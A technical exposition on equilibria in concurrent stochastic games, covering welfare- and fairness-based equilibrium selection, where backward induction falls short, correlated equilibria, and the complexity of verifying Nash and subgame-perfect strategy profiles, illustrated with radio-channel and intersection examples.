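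An action is weakly dominated if another action is never worse and sometimes better. Deleting such actions is a common shortcut that makes it easier to find some equilibrium, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues warn that it can remove the equilibrium with the best sum. In this table, waiting is weakly dominated. If the other user transmits, a user's delay is 2 either way, but if the other user waits, transmitting gives a delay of 1 and waiting gives 5/2. Deleting waiting as an option would leave only the equilibrium in which both users transmit, with a total delay of 4 instead of 3.

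Neither social-cost equilibrium gives the users equal delays. A later version of the operator, described in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2022 overview, supports social fairness, which minimises the difference between the players' payoffs, as an alternative to social welfare. It also supports correlated equilibria, in which a shared random source sends each player a signal and no player gains by ignoring its own. If a shared coin decides which user transmits first, each has an expected delay of 3/2, whereas the only Nash equilibrium with equal delays gives each user a delay of 2. Finding a correlated equilibrium that maximises social welfare in a stage game requires only a linear program.

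### The cost of a stage game

With a horizon of k, the algorithm solves at most k · |S| stage games, as in the zero-sum case, but each one can be much harder to solve. Linear programming finds the value of a matrix game in polynomial time. Finding even one equilibrium of a bimatrix game is in PPAD, the class of search problems whose solutions exist by a parity argument about directed graphs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in 2020. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff is NP-complete.

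Their method also has to find all the equilibria, and there can be exponentially many. Suppose two devices each pick one of n channels and get a payoff of 1 if they pick the same one, and 0 otherwise. For every nonempty set of channels, there is an equilibrium in which both devices choose uniformly from that set, so there are at least 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for ten channels. In a dispersion game, which rewards players for choosing different actions, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found 6,051 equilibria with eight actions per player and 523,251 with twelve.

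A strategy's support is the set of actions to which it assigns positive probability. If both players have n actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs of supports, which is 9 for two actions and more than 4.2 billion for sixteen. Many pairs can contain equilibria when players are indifferent. In one of the group's examples, player 1 gets 1 or 0 depending only on player 2's action, and player 2 gets 4 or 2 depending only on player 1's. Neither player can affect its own payoff, so every profile is an equilibrium and all nine pairs contain one.

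The difficulty therefore depends more on the number of actions in a state than on the number of states. The radio game's stage games are at most two by two, and their equilibria are easy to find by hand. Large coalitions make the stage games much harder, since a coalition's number of actions grows exponentially with its size.

### More than two coalitions

With only two coalitions, an analyst of a three-player game has to put two players on the same side, which can change the answer. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* illustrates the problem with a public good game. Three players have €10 each and can invest none, half or all of it. A factor f multiplies the total investment, and the players share the result equally. If player i invests kᵢ, its profit is

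(f/3) · (k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − kᵢ

For f = 2, each euro returns only two thirds of a euro to the player who invests it, so independent players invest nothing and make no profit. But if players 2 and 3 form a coalition, each euro they invest returns four thirds of a euro to the pair, so they invest all €20. Player 1 still invests nothing and makes about €13.33, while the pair makes about €6.67 in total. An analyst who grouped the players only to fit the software would wrongly predict that independent players would invest. The paper also reports that the coalition starts investing at lower values of f in a version that lasts three months.

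The extended operator ⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩ takes any number of coalitions and a sum of objectives, one for each coalition. Backward induction still works, with an m-player stage game in each state, but switching to an MDP does not. Suppose user 1 has sent its message but has energy left, while users 2 and 3 are still trying to send theirs. User 1 can still interfere with either of them, so the algorithm cannot drop it from the game. Adding user 1 to user 2's coalition would give user 2 an unfair advantage over user 3.

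The algorithm records which players have reached their targets and which no longer can. These players stay in the game with payoffs fixed at 1 and 0 respectively. Since each player has succeeded, has failed or is still trying, a state in a game with m players can require up to 3ᵐ separate computations at each step.

The stage games are also harder to solve with three players, because an action's expected payoff contains products of the two opponents' probabilities. The labelling conditions are therefore no longer linear, as they are with two players. The software goes through the combinations of supports one at a time and, for each, sets up a nonlinear optimisation problem that maximises the sum of the players' payoffs while requiring every action in a support to be a best response.

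The paper applies this method to a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Defecting always raises a player's payoff, by 1 if both others defect and by 2 otherwise. No support that includes cooperation can meet the condition, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, which gives a total payoff of 3. Full cooperation would give 21, but it is not an equilibrium, so the social-welfare rule excludes it.

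Three players with five actions each have 31³ = 29,791 combinations of supports. The SMT solver Z3 first rules out combinations that cannot contain an equilibrium, and the numerical optimiser IPOPT searches the rest. In a voting game with three players and three actions each, Z3 eliminated 330 of the 343 combinations. With three or more players, an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities even if all payoffs are whole numbers, so a numerical optimiser can in general only approximate it.

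## Which equilibrium backward induction selects, and which it misses

When a stage game has several equilibria, the algorithm keeps the one with the largest sum of payoffs and uses those payoffs to solve the preceding step. This does not always produce the largest sum for the whole game. Players can sustain cooperation in an earlier step by threatening to play an equilibrium with a lower sum later, but the algorithm has already discarded that equilibrium by the time it reaches the earlier step.

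### A penalty for defection

Suppose two players meet twice and add up their payoffs. In stage one, each cooperates or defects:

| | player 2 cooperates | player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In stage two, each picks left or right:

| | player 2 picks left | player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 picks left** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
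| **player 1 picks right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stage two has an equilibrium in which both players pick left, one in which both pick right, and a mixed one worth 3/4 to each player. Backward induction keeps the equilibrium with payoffs (3, 3) and adds 3 to every payoff in stage one. A player then gets 8 instead of 7 by defecting against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 3 by defecting against a defector, so both defect and each gets 1 + 3 = 4.

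The players can do better if both follow this plan: cooperate in stage one, then pick left if both cooperated and right otherwise. Seen from stage one, the totals are now:

| | player 2 cooperates | player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 cooperates** | 7, 7 | 1, 6 |
| **player 1 defects** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

A lone defector gets 5 + 1 = 6, which is less than 7. After a defection, neither player gains by refusing to carry out the penalty, because right is the best response to right. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Its payoffs sum to 14, compared with 8 for backward induction.

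The penalty works because it lowers a defector's payoff by 2, while defecting gains only 1. If we replace the stage-one payoffs 4 and 5 with M and M + 1, the gain from defecting is still 1, and backward induction still gives each player 4. Under the plan, each player gets M + 3, and a lone defector would get M + 2. The players' total payoff under the plan therefore exceeds their total under backward induction by 2(M + 3) − 8 = 2M − 2, which grows without bound as M increases.

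The players might not carry out the penalty, since it hurts both of them. After a defection, they could agree to ignore it, pick left and get 3 each instead of 1. Subgame perfection only rules out gains that one player can make by changing strategy alone. If the players can renegotiate between stages, 4 each is probably the better prediction. If they cannot talk, or if a designer has fixed their programs in advance, the threat is more believable.

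### Remembering who defected

Stage two appears four times in the game tree, once after each joint action in stage one. The plan is to play left at one of these nodes and right at the other three. If the model is in the same state at all four, a solver that merges nodes with the same state and time reduces them to one, and the players can no longer react to a defection. Their stage-two play then adds the same amount to every payoff in stage one, so both defect in stage one, and the best remaining equilibrium gives each player 4.

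A modeller can restore the missing information by adding a state bit that records whether anyone has defected. The merged graph then has two nodes for stage two, and the plan is possible again. But backward induction still gives each player 4, because it selects (3, 3) at both nodes. To find the better equilibrium, a solver needs both this bit and a different way of selecting equilibria.

### Best at each stage or best from the start

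Yan and colleagues distinguish between local and global optimality. Under local optimality, the equilibrium at each node has the largest sum given the payoffs that follow. Under global optimality, the sum from the initial state is the largest that any subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves. They prove that some games have no equilibrium that is globally optimal in every subgame. In the two-stage game, for example, the best equilibrium from the start requires the players to accept (1, 1) after a defection, although (3, 3) is an equilibrium there too. Yan and colleagues therefore define the best equilibrium relative to a fixed initial state.

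They also prove that backward induction can fall short of the global optimum by any amount, using an example with no penalty. One node in the second stage has three equilibria, with payoffs (0, 8), (0, 8/5) and (5, 2). Backward induction keeps (0, 8) because it has the largest sum. Player 1 would get nothing there, so it avoids the node, and the players end up with (1, 1 + φ), where φ can be any negative number. If both players expected (5, 2) at the node, player 1 would move to it, and the sum would be 7. The shortfall is 7 − (2 + φ) = 5 − φ, which is 1,005 for φ = −1,000.

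The players need no memory here because the node can be its own state, so a solver can miss the best equilibrium even when merging does no harm. Yan and colleagues note that these results also apply to concurrent stochastic games without neural networks. For turn-based games on trees, they cite a 2006 polynomial-time algorithm that finds optimal subgame-perfect equilibria but cannot handle simultaneous moves.

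### What the 2020 proof establishes

In Lemma 6 of their 2020 paper, Kwiatkowska and colleagues claim that their method finds subgame-perfect social-welfare equilibria of the game tree with n steps. The proof relies on the facts that the method selects a social-welfare equilibrium in every stage game and that backward induction returns a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

These facts imply that no player can gain by deviating after any history, and that each stage equilibrium has the largest sum available given the payoffs already stored for later steps. The total may still not be the largest among all subgame-perfect equilibria of the tree, because a different choice at a later node would change the stage games before it.

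The two-stage game satisfies the lemma's assumptions if each player's objective is the reward collected until play reaches an end state after stage two. The method returns a sum of 8, but the tree has an equilibrium with a sum of 14. The lemma is therefore correct only if "social-welfare" means best at each stage. Yan and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2020 paper, likewise describe the earlier method as considering only local optimality when there is a step limit.

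Theorem 2 of the 2020 paper states that, in games without a step limit and for any ε > 0, enough iterations produce a strategy profile that is optimal for social welfare and from which no player can gain more than ε. The proof of the ε bound compares the game with deeper and deeper trees, and the two-stage example does not affect it. For welfare optimality, the proof relies only on choosing the best equilibrium in each bimatrix game, so it has the same gap as the lemma.

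As a result, some answers from the model checker are more reliable than others. Consider the formula

⟨⟨p₁:p₂⟩⟩max≥x(Rʳ¹[C≤2] + Rʳ²[C≤2])

for the two-stage game. If the algorithm reports that it is true, the computed strategies prove that an equilibrium with a sum of at least x exists. If it reports that the formula is false, a better equilibrium may still exist. For x = 10 the algorithm reports "false", although there is an equilibrium with a sum of 14.

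An analyst can sometimes rule out a better equilibrium by treating both players as a single decision maker who maximises the sum of their payoffs, because no equilibrium can exceed this maximum. In the two-slot radio game, the maximum is 2 and backward induction reaches it, so taking turns is globally optimal. In the two-stage game, the maximum is 14 and backward induction finds a sum of only 8, so this check doesn't rule out a better equilibrium.

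### Optimising the whole tree at once

To find the best equilibrium exactly, Yan and colleagues write the conditions for all nodes of the tree as one optimisation problem. For each node h that is not a leaf, the unknowns are the players' probabilities μ₁ʰ and μ₂ʰ and their expected payoffs V₁ʰ and V₂ʰ from there on. Write Zᵢʰ(a, b) for player i's expected total from h if the players now choose a and b:

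Zᵢʰ(a, b) = r_A + r_S + Σ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · Vᵢʰ′

Here s is the state at h, r_A and r_S are player i's rewards for the current step, and the sum runs over the successors h′ of h, with states s′. The constraints for player 1 are

V₁ʰ = Σ μ₁ʰ(a) · μ₂ʰ(b) · Z₁ʰ(a, b), summed over all a and b,
V₁ʰ ≥ Σ μ₂ʰ(b) · Z₁ʰ(a, b), summed over b, for every action a,

and those for player 2 are analogous. The equation defines the player's payoff, and the inequalities ensure that no action would give the player more. The solutions are exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria of the tree, and the program maximises V₁ + V₂ at the root.

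In backward induction, the Z values are already known when the solver reaches a node. Here they are unknowns because they depend on the payoffs at later nodes, so the solver can choose a lower sum at a late node if this allows a higher sum at the root. However, the constraints now multiply unknowns together, which makes the program nonlinear and much harder to solve.

The number of variables is also a problem. With v non-leaf nodes, the program has at most (|A₁| + |A₂| + 2) · v variables, where |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of actions. The two-stage game has five such nodes and needs 30 variables. In the version of the radio game where users get a new message and new energy after every slot, a ten-step tree would need more than 14 million.

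### Frozen subgame improvement

For larger games, Yan and colleagues propose an approximation called frozen subgame improvement, which optimises one path through the tree at a time:

1. Use backward induction to find some subgame-perfect equilibrium.
2. Pick a history that ends one step before the horizon, for example at random.
3. Freeze the strategies and payoffs at all nodes that are not on the path from the root to this history.
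4. Solve the nonlinear program for the nodes on the path, and replace their old strategies and payoffs with the solution.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

With a horizon of k, each round optimises only k nodes. The frozen subgames contain none of these nodes, so their equilibria remain valid and each round again produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The sum of payoffs never falls, because the previous solution is still available.

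The method can get stuck, however, as the two-stage game shows. It starts with a sum of 8. If it picks the history in which both players defected, it can replace (3, 3) after that history with (1, 1). The totals in stage one become:

| | player 2 cooperates | player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **player 1 cooperates** | 7, 7 | 3, 8 |
| **player 1 defects** | 8, 3 | 2, 2 |

Now there is an equilibrium in which one player defects and the other cooperates. The cooperator gets 3 and would get only 2 by defecting as well. The sum has risen to 11, but no single further round can raise it. Reaching 14 requires a penalty after each player's lone defection. These two histories lie on different paths, and adding a penalty to only one leaves the sum at 11. The method can therefore reach 14 only if the solver happens to add one of the penalties without immediate benefit.

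Yan and colleagues tested a prototype on the parking problem described earlier, in which two vehicles compete for two spaces. When each vehicle was rewarded only for saving time, backward induction and frozen subgame improvement found the same equilibrium, with a total reward of −5. They then added a bonus of 5.5 for vehicle 2 for visiting a certain cell. Backward induction returned the same strategies, while frozen subgame improvement found an equilibrium with a total reward of −4.5.

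In a version with correlated equilibria (discussed below) and a limit of six steps, backward induction found a plan in which vehicle 2 collects the bonus and vehicle 1 goes to the nearest space. Vehicle 2 then has too little time to reach the other space, and the total is −2.5. Frozen subgame improvement found a plan with a higher total in which both vehicles park. With eight steps, both methods found the same plan, worth −1.5.

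For Nash equilibria with eight steps, backward induction took 1.4 seconds and the improvement took between 1.1 and 3.8 seconds, depending on how much of the model it optimised at once. These times are for a small model. The prototype can correct poor choices between equilibria, as in the example with φ, but because it works on merged nodes, it cannot find penalties that depend on history unless the state records what happened.

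### Correlated equilibria

A correlated equilibrium can raise the sum in a different way. A shared random source draws a joint action from a distribution that all players know, and recommends to each player its part of that action.

Write p(a) for the probability of joint action a, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except player i. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every pair of actions b and c,

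Σ p(b, a₋ᵢ) · (uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)) ≥ 0, summed over a₋ᵢ.

This means a player who receives the recommendation b does not expect to gain by playing c instead. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these conditions, so the best correlated equilibrium of a stage game has at least as large a sum as the best Nash equilibrium.

In the last table, the best Nash equilibrium has a sum of 11, but a correlated equilibrium can do better. Suppose the source picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both cooperate, only player 1 defects, or only player 2 defects. If player 1 is told to cooperate, player 2 is equally likely to have been told to cooperate or defect. Cooperating then gives player 1 an expected (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and defecting gives (8 + 2)/2 = 5, so player 1 has no reason to disobey. If player 1 is told to defect, player 1 knows that player 2 will cooperate, and defecting gives 8 instead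 of 7. The same holds for player 2. Each player gets 6 on average, for a sum of 12.

The recommendations have to be private, because player 1 would defect and get 8 if it could see that the source had told both players to cooperate. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) calls the signals public, but its formal definition gives each player its own signal.

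Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. Their conditions are linear because the unknowns are the probabilities of joint actions, so different players' probabilities are never multiplied together. A single linear program can therefore find the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs without enumerating all equilibria. In experiments by Kwiatkowska and colleagues on one-shot games with three players and four actions each, finding the best Nash equilibrium took up to 598.5 seconds, and finding the best correlated one took 0.08 seconds. With ten players and two actions each, the search for a Nash equilibrium exceeded the 30-minute limit, while the linear program took 1.2 seconds. The number of unknowns still grows exponentially with the number of players, and the ten-player game has 1,024.

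In stochastic games, correlated equilibria are faster to compute than Nash equilibria in some models and slower in others. In an aircraft model with 36,639 states, Yan and colleagues took 26.7 seconds to compute Nash equilibria and 5.8 seconds to compute correlated ones. In the parking problem with eight steps, correlated equilibria took 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.4 for Nash equilibria.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues also found that a shared signal improves outcomes in a model of three phone users, each of whom can raise their phone's transmission power but interferes with the others by doing so. An attempt to raise the power can fail. The shared signal lets the users coordinate who tries next, so at most one phone raises its power at a time. Without it, each user has to randomise independently, and the resulting interference lowers their rewards.

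Backward induction has the same problem when players share a signal. In the two-stage game, the correlated equilibrium with the largest sum in stage two is still (3, 3). Defecting is then better in stage one whatever the other player does, so neither player cooperates under any signal, and the total is again 8. The result that backward induction can fall arbitrarily far short also applies to correlated equilibria.

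### Social fairness

The equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs may leave some players much worse off than others. Social fairness instead selects the equilibrium with the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this rule with three cars at an intersection. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which do not cross each other. A car that gets through safely receives 5, a car that yields receives −5, and if all three yield, each receives −10. In an accident, a car with the right of way receives −100 and one that should have yielded receives −1,000. The rules select very different behaviour:

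| rule | what the cars do | expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| social welfare, Nash or correlated | car 2 yields, the others proceed | 5, −5, 5 |
| social fairness, Nash | car 1 yields, and the others yield with probability 0.86 and 0.99 | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 |
| social fairness, correlated | a fair coin decides whether car 2 yields or the other two do | 0, 0, 0 |

Without a shared signal, the cars come close to equality only by almost always yielding, which is bad for all of them. With a signal, they achieve exact equality, and the sum falls only from 5 to 0.

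The stag hunt from the beginning shows a weakness of the fairness rule. Its Nash equilibria have payoffs (6, 9) and (2, 4). The gap is 3 in the first and 2 in the second, so social fairness selects (2, 4), although both sides prefer (6, 9). Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention another notion of fairness from earlier work that maximises the lowest payoff, which would select (6, 9).

For two players, the software finds the fairest Nash equilibrium by listing all equilibria and comparing the gaps between the players' payoffs, so this takes as long as finding the equilibrium with the highest social welfare. It does not support this option for more players. For correlated equilibria, it minimises p_max − p_min under the conditions given above, where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest expected payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define these two numbers with if-then constraints, which linear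 solvers do not accept, so they use the SMT solver Z3. For a game with eight players and two actions each, Z3 did not finish within 30 minutes, while maximising the sum of payoffs with a linear solver took 0.3 seconds.

The if-then constraints seem avoidable. The program only needs to require that p_max is at least, and p_min at most, every player's payoff. Minimising the difference then makes p_max the highest payoff and p_min the lowest, and the problem is an ordinary linear program. The long running times therefore come more from the if-then encoding than from the difficulty of finding fair equilibria.

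In the slotted ALOHA protocol, fairness adds little to the total expected time if the users have a shared signal. To minimise the total, users send in a fixed order, and the last one waits longest. In the fair correlated equilibrium, the signal picks the first sender uniformly at random and later favours users with fewer failed attempts, who have had fewer chances to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total differs from the optimum by less than 2%. Without a signal, two users can also achieve equal times, but they sometimes send simultaneously and lose more time overall.

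### Getting independent agents to play the same equilibrium

None of these methods ensures that separately designed agents use strategies from the same equilibrium. The two separately programmed radios collided because their strategies came from different equilibria.

Equilibria with penalties require even more agreement, because the players must also expect the same response to events that should never happen. Suppose player 1 follows the plan with the penalty in the two-stage game, while player 2 uses the strategy from backward induction, which is to defect and then pick left. In stage one, player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 0. In stage two, player 1 picks right as a penalty and player 2 picks left, so both get 0. Player 1 ends with a total of 0 and player 2 with 5. Each has followed its part of an equilibrium, but either equilibrium would have given player 1 at least 4.

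A common designer or a published standard can specify one equilibrium. Running the same solver on every device may not be enough, because the tie-breaking rule in PRISM-games does not determine which device goes first in the radio game. The standard would also need a convention, such as letting the device with the lower serial number go first, and each device would have to know the other's number.

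A signal that both users observe, such as a coin toss, can replace such a convention. They must observe it before they act, and they must agree on what it means. If radio users try to arrange this by exchanging messages, those messages may collide too.

If two identical devices have no signal and nothing to distinguish them, they must run the same strategy. In the two-slot game, that leaves only the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is worth 3/4 to each user instead of 1. But the coin-tossing strategy guarantees 3/4 against any opponent, so a user who follows it does not need to know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

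## Checking whether a proposed strategy profile is an equilibrium

A published standard for the radio channel would specify one strategy for each device. Before adopting it, a manufacturer would want to know whether any user could gain by reprogramming their own device to deviate from the standard. This is the verification problem for strategy profiles, where the task is to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium rather than to find one.

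### Checking and computing

With a step limit, some equilibrium always exists, because backward induction produces one from the equilibria of the stage games. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player a payoff within prescribed bounds is harder. According to *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026), no algorithm can decide this for all games that have no step limit, even if there are only ten players and play is certain to end. With a step limit, one can add the bounds to the nonlinear program from the previous section, but that program has unknowns for every node of the tree.

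If all players follow a given strategy profile, the game becomes a Markov chain, which determines each player's payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher payoff in the Markov decision process created by fixing the others' strategies. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025) uses this method for memoryless strategies, with a small tolerance.

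For memoryless strategies, the chain and the MDPs have no more states than the game. Finite-memory strategies can make them far larger, because the numbers of memory states multiply. Ten transducers with eight memory states each have 8¹⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (2023), Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard study the same checking problem for games that never end, with a finite machine describing the profile.

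### Four profiles for two time slots

Suppose each radio user wants its message to arrive within two slots, and q = 1/2. Here are four profiles that someone might propose:

- **Rush:** each user transmits as soon as it can.
- **Rush or give up:** both users transmit in the first slot, but a user that has waited stays silent in the second.
- **Strict turns:** user 1 transmits in the first slot and user 2 in the second, but if both waited in the first slot, both wait again.
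- **Flexible turns:** the users take turns in the same way, but if both waited in the first slot, both transmit in the second.

In both versions of taking turns, user 1 also transmits in the second slot if it waited while user 2 transmitted.

| profile | each user's payoff | best payoff from deviating alone | Nash equilibrium | subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rush | 1/2 | 1 | no | no |
| rush or give up | 1/2 | 1 | no | no |
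| strict turns | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| flexible turns | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Under "rush", user 1 can gain by waiting in the first slot. User 2 then transmits alone, and user 1 transmits without interference in the second slot, which raises user 1's chance of success from 1/2 to 1.

The same plan works against "rush or give up", but user 1 has to change two decisions. It must wait in the first slot and then transmit in the second, where its original strategy prescribes silence. If it changes only the first decision, its chance falls to 0.

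"Strict turns" has the same flaw as the earlier plan in which user 2 stays silent if user 1 has waited. Both messages are certain to arrive if the users follow "Strict turns", but after two waits either user could raise its chance of delivering its message from 0 to 1 by transmitting. "Flexible turns" corrects this flaw.

### Two theorems about the cost of checking

Rajasekaran and Vardi proved that, when there is a step limit, checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Under the same limit, checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, and most complexity theorists believe that it is strictly smaller. The proofs first appeared in *The Verification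 Problem for the Subgame Perfect Equilibrium and the Nash Equilibrium* (2025), and the journal version followed in May 2026.

Rajasekaran and Vardi call the result highly counterintuitive, since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium and one would expect the stricter condition to be harder to check. Perfect equilibrium, another refinement of Nash equilibrium, is harder to check. A Nash equilibrium is perfect if each player's strategy remains optimal under some pattern of arbitrarily small mistakes by all players. In a one-shot game, checking whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium is easy, but *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) proves that checking whether it is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even for three players who always receive identical payoffs.

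The two theorems concern b-bounded games, in which only a constant number of players act in any state. Each player has a set of target states, and its payoff is the probability of visiting one of them within the horizon. A transducer describes each player's strategy. Two further details of the input affect the results:

- The horizon is written in binary, so a horizon of one million takes up only 20 digits. The number of steps can therefore be exponential in the length of the input.
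- All probabilities in the game and the transducers have a fixed number of digits. The probability of reaching a target can still need far more digits, because every step multiplies in new factors.

### Checking subgame perfection in little memory

The check for subgame perfection uses a product Markov chain, whose states combine a game state, one memory state for each player and the time. For "strict turns", two memory states per user are enough, m₀ for the first slot and m₁ afterwards. If both users follow the profile, the chain runs through

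(s₀, m₀, m₀, 0) → (s₁, m₁, m₁, 1) → (s₃, m₁, m₁, 2)

with probability 1. Deviations can lead to eight other product states, such as (s₀, m₁, m₁, 1), where both users have waited. The transducers read only game states, so their memory stays well defined even after a player has departed from its strategy.

In general, the product chain is too large to store in polynomial memory, and so are some of the probabilities computed from it. For example, if a player reaches its target with probability 3/4 in each step, its probability of reaching it within a million steps is 1 − (1/4)^1,000,000, which takes two million binary digits to write.

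Rajasekaran and Vardi show that a program can nevertheless compute any single digit of such a probability in polynomial space. One way to do so is to split the journey in half repeatedly. Write Pₙ(x, y) for the probability of going from product state x to y in n steps, and let play stay at the target once it gets there. Then

P₂ₙ(x, y) = Σ_z Pₙ(x, z) · Pₙ(z, y)

The sum runs over all possible midpoints z. For a million steps, about 20 rounds of halving reach single steps, whose probabilities the program reads from the input. It adds and multiplies column by column, as in school arithmetic, storing only its current position and a carry. It recomputes any other digit when needed. This saves memory but repeats a great deal of work, so the method can still take exponential time.

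### One changed action is enough

A player might deviate at many points, and trying every alternative strategy would take far too long. Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid this with a lemma that game theorists know as the one-shot deviation principle. If a profile is not subgame-perfect, then at some reachable product state, some player can gain by changing its action once and following its original strategy from then on. A state is reachable if some possible history leads to it, even if several players must deviate along the way.

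To see why the lemma holds, fix a player. Let U(x) be its payoff from product state x if everyone follows the profile, and W(x) the most it could get from x by changing its own strategy in any way. If the player can gain anywhere, there is a reachable state with W(x) > U(x). Choose one that occurs as late as possible. At every state y that can come next, the player can no longer gain, so W(y) = U(y). Therefore

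W(x) = maxₐ Σ_y P(x, a)(y) · W(y) = maxₐ Σ_y P(x, a)(y) · U(y) > U(x)

where P(x, a)(y) is the probability of moving to y if the player picks a and the others follow their strategies. Some action a at x must then give the player more than U(x), even though it returns to its original strategy in the next step. (If the player has already visited its target, its payoff is fixed at 1 and there is nothing to check.)

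"Rush or give up" shows why the program has to look at states that the profile never reaches. Changing only the first action does not help user 1, but if user 1 has waited while user 2 transmitted, one change in the second slot raises its chance from 0 to 1. For "strict turns", the checks for all six situations with a step left are:

| situation | payoffs under the profile | can one change help? |
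|---|---|---|
| start | 1, 1 | no |
| both waited (s₀) | 0, 0 | yes, either user gets 1 by transmitting |
| only user 1 transmitted (s₁) | 1, 1 | no |
| only user 2 transmitted (s₂) | 1, 1 | no |
| both transmitted and succeeded (s₃) | 1, 1 | no |
| both transmitted and failed (s₄) | 0, 0 | no, neither has energy left |

The full algorithm goes through the product states one at a time. For each reachable state, it tries every action of every player who can act there and compares the resulting payoff with the payoff under the profile. Both are probabilities that may have exponentially many digits, so the algorithm reads them from the front, one digit at a time, until it finds a difference. It needs to store only a few digits and the current position, which is a number of polynomial length.

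This proves an upper bound. Rajasekaran and Vardi do not show that checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, so a faster method may exist.

### Finding the best deviation from the start

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by switching strategies at the start of the game, but the new strategy may differ from the old one at any step. To check whether a player can gain, Rajasekaran and Vardi build the MDP that the player faces when the others follow their transducers. Its states record the game state, the others' memory states and the time. They compute the optimal value by backward induction and compare it with the player's payoff under the profile. The MDP has at most exponentially many states, and its values have at most exponentially many digits, so the check takes exponential time.

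For user 1 under "rush or give up", the MDP is small. If user 1 waits and user 2 transmits, play reaches s₂ with one slot left, where the best action is worth 1. Waiting in the first slot is therefore also worth 1, while transmitting is worth 1/2. These values do not depend on what user 1's own strategy prescribes in s₂, because a player who deviates can change that choice too.

If a profile fails the check for subgame perfection at a state that play reaches with positive probability under the profile, it is not a Nash equilibrium either, because a player can gain by changing its action there. "Rush" fails in this way at the start. "Strict turns" and "rush or give up" fail only at states they never reach, and only one of them is a Nash equilibrium. To determine which, the checker has to work out whether a player could profit from steering play towards such a state.

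### Why the Nash check can take exponential time

Rajasekaran and Vardi show that no essentially faster method exists by reducing a known EXPTIME-complete problem to the Nash check. The problem is to decide whether an alternating Turing machine accepts when it may use only polynomially many tape cells. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. An alternating machine can have a choice of next moves. It accepts at an existential step if at least one of the moves leads to acceptance, and at a universal step if all of them do.

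The reduction turns the machine into a game in which one player has a choice at the start:

- **Take a fixed payoff.** The player reaches its target with probability 3/4 in each step. With F as the number of states visited, including the first, there are F − 1 steps, so the payoff is 1 − (1/4)^(F−1).
- **Start a simulation of the machine.** The player picks the moves at existential steps, and fair coin tosses pick them at universal steps. The player reaches its target if the machine accepts.

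If the machine accepts, the player has a plan that succeeds for every sequence of coin tosses, so the simulation is worth 1. If the machine does not accept, every plan fails for at least one sequence. That sequence has probability at least (1/2)^(F−1), so the simulation is worth at most 1 − (1/2)^(F−1). The fixed payoff lies between this bound and 1. With F = 5, for example, the fixed payoff is about 0.996, while the simulation is worth 1 if the machine accepts and at most 0.9375 if it doesn't.

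A profile in which the player takes the fixed payoff is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the machine does not accept, so anyone who can check the profile can also decide whether the machine accepts.

The tape can have exponentially many different contents, but the game must stay small, so the tape can be stored in the other players' transducers. Each player remembers one cell and announces its symbol when the machine reads that cell. If these players' payoffs are fixed in advance, they gain nothing by announcing the wrong symbol. Rajasekaran and Vardi had already assigned one player to each cell in a proof about games without chance, in *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems* (2022). The simulation may need exponentially many steps, but that number can be written in binary as a horizon with polynomially many digits.

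### Why the stronger condition is easier to check

In the game built from the machine, the proposed profile must also specify what the player would do after starting the simulation. The Nash condition does not restrict this part of the strategy, because play under the profile never reaches it. The checker therefore cannot rely on it and must work out how well the best possible plan would do.

Subgame perfection requires the player to act optimally in the simulation too. If its transducer prescribes a suboptimal action at any reachable state, the checker can reject the profile after finding one profitable change. If no such change exists, the payoffs under the profile are the best each player could achieve. In both cases, the checker evaluates only the given strategies, with at most one action altered.

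In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018), Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues found a similar difference in MDPs whose horizon is written in binary. Evaluating a fixed policy can be done in polynomial space, but deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete, even if the only goal is to reach a target. Unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, searching through all policies that have a short description and produce a small Markov chain cannot solve this problem in general, because an optimal policy need not take such a simple form.

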